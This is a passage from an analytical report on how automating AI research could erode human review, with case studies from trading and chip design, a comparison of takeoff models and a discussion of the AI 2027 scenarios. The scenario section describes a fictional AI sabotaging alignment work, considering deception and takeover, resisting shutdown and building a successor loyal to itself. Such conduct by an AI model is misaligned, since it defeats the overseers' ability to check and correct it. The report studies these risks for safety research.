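The guidance doesn't always require people to understand how a model works. When checking the theory behind a model is impractical, a bank can compare the model's results with those of other models instead. A bank with an urgent business need can even use a model before validating it, if it pays more attention to the model's limits and considers extra controls. The guidance also isn't binding. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

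A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must work out their own controls for them. Bodkin and colleagues cite this as a sign that even the most mature discipline of model-risk management doesn't yet cover such systems. The exclusion may also be sensible, since the guidance concerns models that produce numerical estimates, and an agent that writes code needs different checks. The guidance covers banks and would not apply to an AI company.

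### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, ice crystals blocked the aircraft's speed sensors for less than a minute, and the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed. One of the two co-pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the water a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

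A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but the crew never identified the stall. As the aircraft slowed further, its computers rejected the speed readings as too low to be valid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to be a mistake.

The co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. This resembles the loss of practice that Bainbridge warned about. The BEA recommended more training in manual flying, and regulators later required more stall-recovery training.

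This case bears only on the part of the claim about understanding, because the autopilot didn't make the flight faster. Aviation as a whole also provides evidence against the claim, because fatal accidents became much rarer over the decades when cockpit automation spread. Automation can leave pilots less able to handle a rare emergency and still make flying safer overall.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and securities.

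At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. In an earlier sale of this kind, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time, it used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes.

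The algorithm in effect treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But in much of that trading, high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second) were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then, the algorithm was already selling faster in response to the rising volume.

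Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) calculate in *The Flash Crash* that the E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then stabilised, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes, although the algorithm kept selling for the first few minutes.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short halts followed by a coordinated reopening. They conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but didn't cause it.

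The second phase affected individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices fell too fast, and staff had to decide whether to continue. They considered whether the price data were wrong and whether exchanges would cancel their trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some traded by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could handle only some of their usual shares. Many firms withdrew completely. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

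The exchange's halt stopped all E-mini trading at once, and it helped. The firms' separate pauses made the second phase worse by removing buyers while other firms' customers were still selling. So a pause that protects one firm can harm the system if others keep trading.

The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, and the SEC introduced trading pauses for individual shares in the S&P 500. The regulators took almost five months to publish their full explanation of what had happened in half an hour.

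### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of an error in software that sent customers' orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the error arose.

The software contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a large order into smaller ones and used a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

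In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work.

When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg. Because Power Peg had no working counter, it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

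From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg then started on those too.

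A simple automatic limit would probably have prevented most of the loss. The unwanted trades built up in an account that was supposed to hold at most $2 million, but nothing stopped the orders when the account went over. At an average of about $150 million a minute, the trades would have reached that limit in less than a second. Knight relied on people to watch a screen that didn't show the limits and that fell behind when trading was heavy.

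Knight's staff didn't understand what their system was doing, but automation was only partly to blame for that. People had written all the code, and Knight's staff had forgotten what some of it did. Automation did more to increase the damage, because a clerk making the same mistake by hand could not have made 4 million trades before anyone noticed. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

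The SEC had already adopted a rule to prevent such failures in November 2010. It required brokers to block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits before they reached the market, and Knight had to comply from July 2011. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that it did, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without asking what would happen if the order software itself failed.

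Knight had also missed a warning. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem but didn't consider whether other systems could send bad orders.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The firm also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed software, controlled its orders and responded to incidents.

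### Chip design

Chip design is the most useful case for judging whether checking can grow along with automation. Engineers used to specify circuits in great detail by hand. Now they describe what a chip should do in a programming language, and software turns most of that description into circuits. This lets them design far larger chips but gives them more to check. A company can't patch a faulty circuit like a program, so if the first chips don't work properly, it may have to pay for a new version and wait months for it.

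The chip industry responded by hiring more engineers to check designs, which it calls verification. According to Siemens, which sells chip-design software and runs a regular industry survey, demand for verification engineers grew by 6.2% a year between 2007 and 2022, reaching about 2.5 times its starting level. Demand for design engineers grew by 2.7% a year, reaching about 1.5 times its starting level. Designers also spent 49% of their time on verification in the 2022 survey, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* finds that verification takes about half of all project time.

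For most of the past 20 years, this seemed to work. First-silicon success, the share of projects whose first chips are good enough to go into production, stayed in a fairly stable range while designs became more complex, according to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*. It then fell:

| Survey | First-silicon success |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 14.4% |
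| 2026 | 5% |

The drop after 2022 is hard to interpret because the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, and Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against direct comparison with earlier years. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method, but 5% of the 320 people surveyed about such chips in 2026 is only about 16 people. Many participants worked on processors and AI chips, which are among the hardest to get right. Siemens also has a commercial interest in showing that verification is difficult.

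Harry Foster, who leads the survey at Siemens, argues in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* that the problem itself has changed, and that no single cause, such as a shortage of engineers or too little automation, is to blame. Modern chips combine many processors with software, and each part can pass its checks while the whole fails, because the parts interact in ways that no one team was responsible for.

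AI doesn't seem to have solved the problem so far. In the same survey, 82.8% of participants used AI or machine learning for verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly, according to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*. Users report faster debugging, but name lack of trust in the results as one of the main obstacles. The survey can't show whether first-silicon success would have been lower without AI.

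A low rate of first-silicon success means that companies find more of the faults after making the first chips, when fixing them costs more, not that they sell faulty chips. So the industry has kept most of its errors under control, but at a rising cost.

Chip companies pay for this checking because they bear the cost of a mistake, quickly and visibly. An AI company has the same incentive to find a bug that ruins a training run, but a weaker one to find a subtle fault in a model's aims, which may not cost the company anything for years and may mostly harm other people. Chip engineers can also check a design against a specification of what it should do, but alignment researchers have no such specification.

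The number of verification engineers also grew slowly, at 6.2% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 11 and a half years. If AI research sped up severalfold within a year or two, companies could not hire and train reviewers nearly that fast, so most of the extra checking would have to come from AI systems.

### How far the comparison goes

The trading cases support the narrower point that speed makes weak checking more dangerous. Knight missed a server, a small mistake that a second technician could have found in minutes. The logs that AI agents leave could go unread, as Knight's warning emails did. Knight's response to its 2011 loss is also a warning for AI companies, whose repairs after incidents in 2026 concentrated on containment and the behaviour of particular models.

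But none of these systems improved itself. Knight's software was no better at trading after 45 minutes than when it started. The flash crash had a feedback loop, in which selling increased trading volume and higher volume increased selling, but the algorithm followed the same rule throughout, unlike a research system that helps build its successor.

The losses were also limited. Exchanges could cancel trades, and Knight became part of another company in 2013. Even after the 2008 crisis, in which millions of people lost their jobs and homes, governments were able to respond. If an AI system took control from people, they might not be able to.

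In trading, the failures were obvious within minutes because prices moved and firms lost money. The mortgage case is a better guide to undetected misalignment, since the securities looked safe for years and many institutions relied on similar assumptions. But a misaligned AI system might hide the problem by changing its behaviour during an inspection, which the flawed mortgage formulas did not do.

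Some industries already require certain people to show that they understand a system before running it. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose similar audits for AI companies, point to the rules for nuclear operators and pharmaceutical manufacturers. These rules cover systems based on well-understood principles, so an examiner knows what a correct answer looks like. An auditor asking about an AI model's behaviour wouldn't have that advantage.

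## Do takeoff models treat human review as a limit on speed?

Checking takes about half of project time in chip design, so any forecast of how fast new chips could come out would have to account for it. Human review could slow AI research in a similar way. If a person must read and approve each result before anyone builds on it, research can't go much faster than people can read.

The main models of takeoff don't treat human review as a limit on speed. Their forecasts describe a company that doesn't wait for people to understand its research, and nobody can use them to estimate how much waiting would slow the company down.

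### Models of the research loop

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), published by Forethought, presents a simulation that starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company's stock of chips stays constant after that.

Let S be the level of software, L the research labour, C the computing power for experiments and R the combined research effort. Leaving out constants, the model is:

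software added per month = R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L = S

None of the three lines has a term for people. The first is the earlier equation in a different form, with the same λ and β. In the second, α sets the weight of labour relative to experiments. The third again makes labour proportional to software.

In this model, r equals λα/β. Davidson and Houlden put it between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also estimate that software progress would jump to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace when AI systems take over the research, and that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. Sampling at random from these ranges, they find about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little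 faith in the exact numbers.

They acknowledge that their scenario leaves out review. It has no "pauses to help humans understand developments", and none to make sure the AI is safe or to assess legal risk. The 60% probability therefore applies to a company that has already stopped waiting for people. The equations also leave out alignment, so an AI researcher that secretly sabotaged its successors would count as the same amount of labour as an honest one.

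Adding reviewers to these equations would change the result substantially. Suppose, for illustration, that human review is another input to research effort and takes over part of labour's exponent, α. Because the number of reviewers stays fixed, only the rest of the exponent contributes to the feedback loop, and r falls in proportion. At the median r of 1.2, r would fall below 1 if review took more than a sixth of the exponent. Progress would then slow down after its initial jump instead of accelerating.

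But this form of equation describes review poorly. It implies that a company with no reviewers would produce no research, when the worry is that such a company would produce research faster.

Davidson's earlier compute-centric model (2023) is broader. According to Davidson and Houlden, it also covers hardware research, growing spending on chips and the period when AI does only part of the work. During that period, people still have tasks to do, and their time can hold up the rest. The same is true in Tadepalli's model, which has many separate research tasks, and a reader could count review as one of them. AI takes over a task in that model once it can do it, so the model doesn't cover a company that stops reviewing before AI can review as well as people do.

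### More inputs, but no reviewers

Cunningham and colleagues list the most inputs. Better algorithms come from human labour, AI capabilities, existing algorithms, and computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers. Those better algorithms, combined with training compute and data, produce more capable models.

They draw these relationships as arrows, each with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates by itself if the loops' strengths add up to more than 1.

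For example, suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability brings 1% more improvements each month. This feedback loop has a strength of 0.8. If existing algorithms also make new ones easier to find, with an elasticity of 0.3, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Now suppose people can't approve improvements as fast as agents propose them, so 1% more capability brings only 0.7% more improvements. The total falls to 0.86, and progress slows.

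Cunningham and colleagues allow a shortage of people to weaken that arrow, but for a different reason. For example, AI systems may lack research "taste", so people are still needed to do part of the research. When discussing which algorithms AI will improve fastest, they mention the resources needed for verification, but they mean checking whether a change works. Checking whether the resulting model is aligned is a separate and harder job.

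In discussing consequences, they raise misalignment and note that sudden gains in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. This describes how speed could weaken checking, but their equations don't include any way for less checking to increase speed. They also leave for later work how a company chooses which research tasks to automate, the decision that would link faster takeoff to weaker checking.

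They build on a 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which adds the wider economy. Better AI raises output, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues restate, five stocks reinforce each other: algorithmic efficiency, data, and computing power for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. Human attention isn't one of them. A single number summarises how strongly the stocks reinforce each other, and growth accelerates if it is above 1.

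In their September paper, Chan and colleagues also report that working paper's finding that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Human review isn't among the four frictions they list, which include limited compute and slow training runs. They discuss the loss of human oversight later, as a consequence of automation, and never treat oversight as a friction that a company could remove to go faster.

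### Forecasting from milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used a different method in *Takeoff Forecast*, written for the scenario *AI 2027*. They estimated how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided that by how many times faster they thought AI would make the research. For instance, they estimated that people would need 19 years to get from an AI system as good as the best human researcher to one that is vastly better. At 25 times the human pace, that would take nine months, and at 250 times, four weeks. In their simulation, the speed-up rises gradually from 25 to 250, and the step takes about four months.

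The first three columns of the table give their estimates, and the last is calculated from the speed-ups. If research goes 25 times as fast, work that used to take 40 hours takes 1.6 hours, so a human step that holds up the next piece of work can't take longer than that.

| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Longest human step in what was a 40-hour task |
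|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (or none, with a 15% chance) | 8 hours |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 1.6 hours |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 10 minutes |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | 1 minute |

In the first row's forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected elite scientists to manage large teams of agents. They expected coding to go about 100 times as fast, but research as a whole only five times as fast, because staff would still wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Some of that is checking, so the fivefold figure includes a little human review, but the forecast doesn't separate it from the time people spend having ideas.

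By the third row, people have hardly any time to review the work. Ten minutes might be enough to read a summary of a week's research, but not to understand it. People could still check the work later, while the research continued, but they would find faults only after agents had built on them.

The forecast also contains a link between poor checking and slower progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would be a scientific problem taking people about five years without AI help. One possible reason is that it's easier to grade code, which passes its tests or doesn't, than to judge whether research contributes to the field. If nobody can judge research well, it is also hard to train AI systems to do research. This would reduce the coupling between faster takeoff and weaker checking, though companies could still move quickly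 on research that a computer can score.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged in December 2025 that the forecast relied substantially on intuition. At the end of that month they announced a successor, the AI Futures model, with revised forecasts of timelines and takeoff.

### The time each generation takes

All the models based on equations like those above treat improvement as continuous. Ord (2026) objects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an AI system has to finish its improvements before the next system can use them. He calls the time for one pass through this loop the generation time.

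Growth is "singular" if capability approaches infinity by a fixed date. Ord proves that this happens exactly when capability grows without any upper bound and generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. If generation times never fall below some minimum, growth can't be singular, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

Ord mentions human control, monitoring, enforced pauses and monthly speed limits as possible restrictions, but leaves them out of the mathematics. Human review could easily be included as part of the generation time.

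Suppose the first generation takes 12 weeks and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without review, the times add up to 24 weeks, so infinitely many generations are finished by then. If each generation also needs a two-week human review, only two are finished by week 24, and 14 by the end of the year.

Review therefore rules out singular growth in this example, but progress can still be fast. If each generation doubled capability, 14 generations would multiply it by about 16,000. If the company cut the review from two weeks to two days, it would finish 98 generations in the year instead of 14. A company can gain more by shortening review as the rest of the loop gets faster.

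Real generation times can't keep halving. Ord thinks they would probably reach a minimum, because each kind of improvement needs some time. Growth would then become a very fast exponential and eventually level off. If training a new model took at least a month and people could do their review during that month, the review would add no delay. Ord also warns that progress could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve didn't change. A steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

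He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times. The figures would be more useful if companies also reported how much of each generation people spent checking the previous model, and whether other work had to wait for them to finish.

### An economy short of human checkers

One economic model does centre on human checking. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as agents become cheap, the scarce resource is people's capacity to verify the agents' work. They model a whole economy, of which an AI company would be one small part.

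People in the model divide a fixed amount of time between measurable work, work that nobody can yet measure, education and practice. Checking and steering agents is a kind of work that nobody can yet measure. Its value depends on the checker's experience as well as her hours, and it combines with measurable work to produce output. Agents can replace people completely in measurable work, but their labour counts only if it is verifiable.

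The verifiable share is the share of tasks that agents do more cheaply than people and whose results people can check at an acceptable cost. Suppose there are ten equally important tasks. If agents are cheaper at eight, people can afford to check five, and four meet both conditions, the verifiable share is 40%. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks agents do more cheaply minus the share people can afford to check, which here is 80% − 50% = 30 percentage points.

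Checking work costs more when the checker's wage is higher and when it takes longer to find out whether the work was right. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was good. In AI research, a bug that crashes a program is found quickly, but a subtle fault in a model's aims takes much longer to discover. By this measure, alignment checking is among the most expensive kinds of verification.

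Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between the work agents can do and the work people can check to widen, because agents keep getting cheaper while people's time stays limited. Firms then have a private reason to use agents' work that nobody has checked. In the paper's model, alignment deteriorates if the gap becomes too wide for the amount of human oversight. The paper also gives an equation in which experience builds up through practice and fades without it, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators.

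In their model, human review can itself speed up automation. When an expert corrects an agent, the system can record the correction and use it as training data, so the next agent needs less help from the expert. This is a reason to expect some human review to disappear without anyone deciding to cut it.

However, the model leaves out the other half of the claim, that AI systems speed up AI research by doing it. In its equation for the growth of knowledge, new knowledge comes from the time people spend on research and from what systems record from experts at work. Because the equation doesn't include agents' labour, it can't produce a software intelligence explosion.

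Someone could combine the two kinds of model by feeding verified agent labour into the research loop. Suppose a company has a million artificial researchers and people can verify 1% of their work. Catalini and colleagues' rule would count them as 10,000 researchers, because it treats unverified labour as adding nothing useful. Davidson and Houlden's equations would count all million.

Both rules remove the problem, because a company would gain no speed by dropping review if unchecked research were worthless, and would do no harm by dropping it if unchecked research were as good as checked research. Coupling requires unchecked work that is good enough to speed up progress but contains flaws that matter later. The agents in the experiments described earlier seem to be in that range, since they did competent engineering but drew some wrong conclusions.

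The table compares the models.

| Model | What drives progress | What people do | Is review a scarce input? | Does alignment appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | AI labour, with a fixed stock of chips | Nothing after full automation | No, by explicit assumption | No |
| Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek | Software, chips and data, paid for by economic growth | Research tasks that AI can't yet do | Not among the five stocks | Not in the condition for acceleration |
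| Cunningham and colleagues | Human labour, AI capabilities, chips and data | Research that AI can't do well | No | Only in the discussion |
| Tadepalli | The share of tasks AI can do, and the cost of running it | Tasks that AI can't yet do | Only if a reader counts it as one of the tasks | Not in the feedback loop |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | The time people would need, divided by AI's speed-up | Direct teams of agents at first | Not separately | Not in the calculation of speed |
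| Ord | The gain from each generation and the time it takes | Not modelled | No, but it would fit as a minimum generation time | As a danger outside the equations |
| Catalini and colleagues | Human research time and recorded expertise | Steer and check agents | Yes | Yes |

### What a review step would do

A simple formula shows how one decision about review could set both the pace of research and the amount of checking. The numbers that follow are illustrations, and no company has published the real ones. Suppose that human review takes a share h of research time, and that AI makes everything else a times as fast:

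overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/a)

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, 10 of them for review. If agents do the other 90 hours of work 50 times as fast, that work takes 1.8 hours. Review still takes 10, so the project takes 11.8 hours, a speed-up of about 8.5. If the company cut review to 1 hour and agents did the other 99 hours of work at the same rate, the project would take just under 3 hours, a speed-up of about 34, which is four times the earlier figure.

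The gain depends heavily on a. If agents only doubled the speed of the other work, moving from 10% review to 1% would make research only about 9% faster. If they made the other work 1,000 times as fast, the same change would make research about nine times as fast. Even with infinitely fast agents, the overall speed-up couldn't exceed 10 times if review still took 10 hours.

The formula already assumes that researchers use the time they save to review more. In the 11.8-hour project, they spend 10 hours, or 85% of the time, reading. A company can escape the limit by moving its former programmers into review only if they weren't already part of the project.

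### When something else is slower

Limited computing power could remove the problem. Suppose that, with a fixed stock of chips, research can't go more than five times as fast however good the agents are, and that people review while experiments run. The projects with 10% and 1% review, which would otherwise have had speed-ups of 8.5 and 34, would then both have a speed-up of 5. Dropping review would not speed up research, and the company could let review take up to 18% of research time without slowing down.

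This depends on experiments and review happening at the same time. If experiments took a fifth of the original research time, couldn't go any faster and had to finish before review began, research would be 3.2 times as fast with review taking 10% of the original time, and 4.4 times as fast with review taking 1%. Cutting review from 10% to 1% would therefore still make research about 40% faster.

A limit of 5 may also be too low. Davidson's calculation, described earlier, gave a ceiling of about 30 for superintelligent researchers on a fixed stock of chips. With that ceiling, review at 10% would limit research long before the chips did.

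A company could also add reviewers. If twice as many people shared the reading, the 10 hours would shrink to 5 and the speed-up would rise from 8.5 to almost 15, with the same amount of checking. This works only if the reading divides neatly, since two reviewers who each read half of an experiment may both miss a fault that depends on the whole. The company would also have to find the extra reviewers, and chip companies took more than a decade to double their verification staff.

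AI tools that help people review faster would need no extra staff. If they made review five times as fast, the overall speed-up would be about 26 times. The table shows each of these cases, all assuming that agents do the other work 50 times as fast.

| Case | Speed-up with 10% review | Speed-up with 1% review | How much faster the company goes by cutting review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else limits research | 8.5 | 34 | 4 times |
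| Chips limit research to 5 times, and review overlaps with experiments | 5 | 5 | No faster |
| Experiments take a fifth of the time and come before review | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.4 times |
| Twice as many reviewers | 15 | 40 | 2.7 times |
| AI tools make review 5 times as fast | 26 | 46 | 1.7 times |

Faster review is only an improvement if it catches as many flaws. Even if reviewers catch 70% of flaws with or without the tools, so that each project is as safe as before, the company finishes three times as many projects a month, and three times as many flaws get through. Whether that is worse depends on the type of danger. The rate per generation matters most for flaws that carry over from one generation of models to the next, while the rate per month matters more for people outside the company who need time to react.

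### Strong, weak or absent coupling

Human review links research speed to checking most strongly when agents do everything else much faster than people can read, people must approve each step before the next begins, no other step is slower than review, and the company is free to drop review. Fast software research with small experiments that need little compute comes closest to meeting these conditions. Anthropic's warning that review could become its bottleneck suggests that at least part of its coding work is moving toward them.

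The coupling is weak if experiments or long training runs take most of the time, if reviewers can work alongside them, or if the agents aren't yet very fast. The last may still be true of research as a whole. The November study of Anthropic implied that research was going roughly two to two and a half times as fast as before, if better software and AI account for the shares estimated earlier. Under the formula, cutting review from 10% of research time to 1% would add only 10% to 20% to that pace. This channel is therefore probably small today, although it would grow quickly if the acceleration did.

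If chips limit the speed of research, or if a rule that companies can't evade fixes the amount of review, a company can't speed up by cutting review. Such a rule would slow research but preserve the review hours. Having agents do the review could even make research faster and checking better, if they find flaws that people would have missed.

This calculation covers only one route from automation to weaker checking. The others, such as the loss of hands-on knowledge, can weaken checking even if a company doesn't cut review hours. If each project still gets 10 hours of review but contains eight times as much code, reviewers have an eighth as much time for each line, and a count of review hours would show no change.

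### Do published models measure it?

None of the models in the comparison measures the coupling. Catalini and colleagues model scarce review but leave out the research loop that the other models include. Those other models have no input for review. A better estimate of r in the takeoff models wouldn't help, because r describes only how speed feeds back into speed, not what the company gave up to get it.

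Measuring the coupling would need at least four numbers: how much research time goes to review, how much faster agents do the rest, how often work waits for a reviewer, and how the share of flaws caught changes with review hours. A company could get the first three from its own records, but the fourth would require the planted-flaw tests described earlier.

Cunningham and colleagues have already asked companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Splitting the spending on people into doing research and checking it would be a small addition. Under the assumptions they use, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible spends on each input in proportion to how much it adds to research. If review took 4% of spending, 1% more review should add about 0.04% to research effort. But that figure leaves out the main purpose of alignment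 checking, which is to stop a bad model from being used. A company that used it to choose its level of review would almost certainly spend too little on review.

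## What do written scenarios of an automated lab assume?

A takeoff model can leave out human review, but a written scenario of an AI company has to describe what the staff do while the agents work. The most detailed scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings, depending on whether OpenBrain slows down to restore checking.

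Their nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, has since published two more scenarios. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, written around the start of 2026, changes some of the original scenario's assumptions. *AI 2040*, from July 2026, describes a world that slows AI progress. Lermen also sketches a failure in an appendix to his paper. The table compares the point in each story where people can no longer follow the research.

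| Scenario | When people lose track | Main cause | Price of keeping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Between April and September 2027, for good | Volume, unreadable reasoning and speed | Some or all of a two-month lead over a Chinese rival |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | At the same time, and again by April 2028 | The same, then mostly speed | About four months, and the lead |
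| Lermen | At the start, without noticing | Summaries that mislead, and trust in them | Not given |
| *AI 2040* | At a planned handover to AI systems | A deliberate decision | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 |

### How OpenBrain's staff fall behind

In *AI 2027*, every OpenBrain researcher manages a team of AI agents by January 2027. In March, the company runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers would at 30 times their normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because research needs more than coding.

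Agent-3 also reasons partly in "neuralese", passing long lists of numbers instead of words from one step of its thinking to the next. Each list can carry more than 1,000 times as much information as a word. Nobody can read these lists, so researchers have to ask the model to translate its thoughts or study them with limited tools.

By April, people need several days to double-check one day of Agent-3's work. If they needed three days and all other work waited for them, each day of research would take four days in total. It would produce four days' worth of progress at the old pace, so OpenBrain would gain nothing from automation. The company instead has an older model, Agent-2, do most of the checking, and people read only a small part of the output.

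In June of the scenario, research goes ten times as fast, and the agents make another week's progress each night. When staff suggest an idea, the agents often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and it didn't look promising. Removing the human researchers would still halve the pace, so their judgement is valuable, but they spend most of their time trying to keep up.

By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 produce a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and OpenBrain's people can "barely follow along anymore". They understand the research about as well as a board of directors understands a company's daily work.

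People lose the ability to read Agent-3's reasoning and most of its output when research is only about four times as fast as before, and the extreme speeds come later. Weaker checking in this story therefore doesn't depend on a very fast takeoff, though the takeoff makes it much harder to repair. Managers who were sceptical of Agent-3's advice add to the problem when they come to rely on it after a run of good short-term decisions.

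The writers acknowledge that the first AI systems to automate research might still reason in mostly honest English. They say this would make misalignment much easier to notice and their story "importantly different and more optimistic".

### The vote

In September, OpenBrain's Agent-3 discovers that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been using its abilities to sabotage them. Probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, show that Agent-4 is often considering deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. But each anomaly could have an innocent explanation, the probes sometimes raise false alarms, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

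A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so the outcome depends on two members' votes.

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not their cause. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, superintelligence arrives by December 2027, and in 2030 AI systems kill almost everyone. Alignment checking partly works in this ending, because it produces a warning that the safety team understands, but the team can't prove the warning is correct before the company has to choose between acting on it and keeping its lead.

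If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, saved in different weeks, about the same research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English.

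These measures differed widely in how much they slowed research. If several dozen new experts made the team five times as large, OpenBrain had only about ten before, to oversee 300,000 agents. Hiring them earlier would have slowed research very little, though more people would have known the company's secrets. OpenBrain had already made the shortage worse in May, when it sidelined or fired staff who sympathised with AI safety because it feared they might leak. Making the AI's reasoning readable slowed research much more. Agent-4 could make research 70 times as fast, while Safer-1, whose reasoning was readable, could make it only 20 times as fast.

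To make up for OpenBrain's slowdown, the US government in effect shuts down the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. DeepCent still catches up by December. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about four months later than in the race ending.

By then, OpenBrain's human researchers can't keep up with the new models either. AI systems have written most of the tests and most of the safety case for the latest one, and the team knows it couldn't detect a mistake afterwards. So people rely on AI systems in both endings. In the slowdown ending, they first spend a few months working with models whose reasoning they can read, and find a training method that gives a model the intended aims.

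The slowdown ending isn't evidence that slowing down works, because the writers set out to find a way for humanity to survive. They wrote the race ending by asking what seemed most plausible, then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control from the same starting point.

The AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario makes the same choice harder. OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind, so it would lose its lead sooner if it slowed down, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The original slowdown ending assumes that the committee can still switch the system off once it has proof. If it can't, restoring review after the warning signs appear may be too late, and the company would have needed to keep review in place all along.

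### Misleading reports

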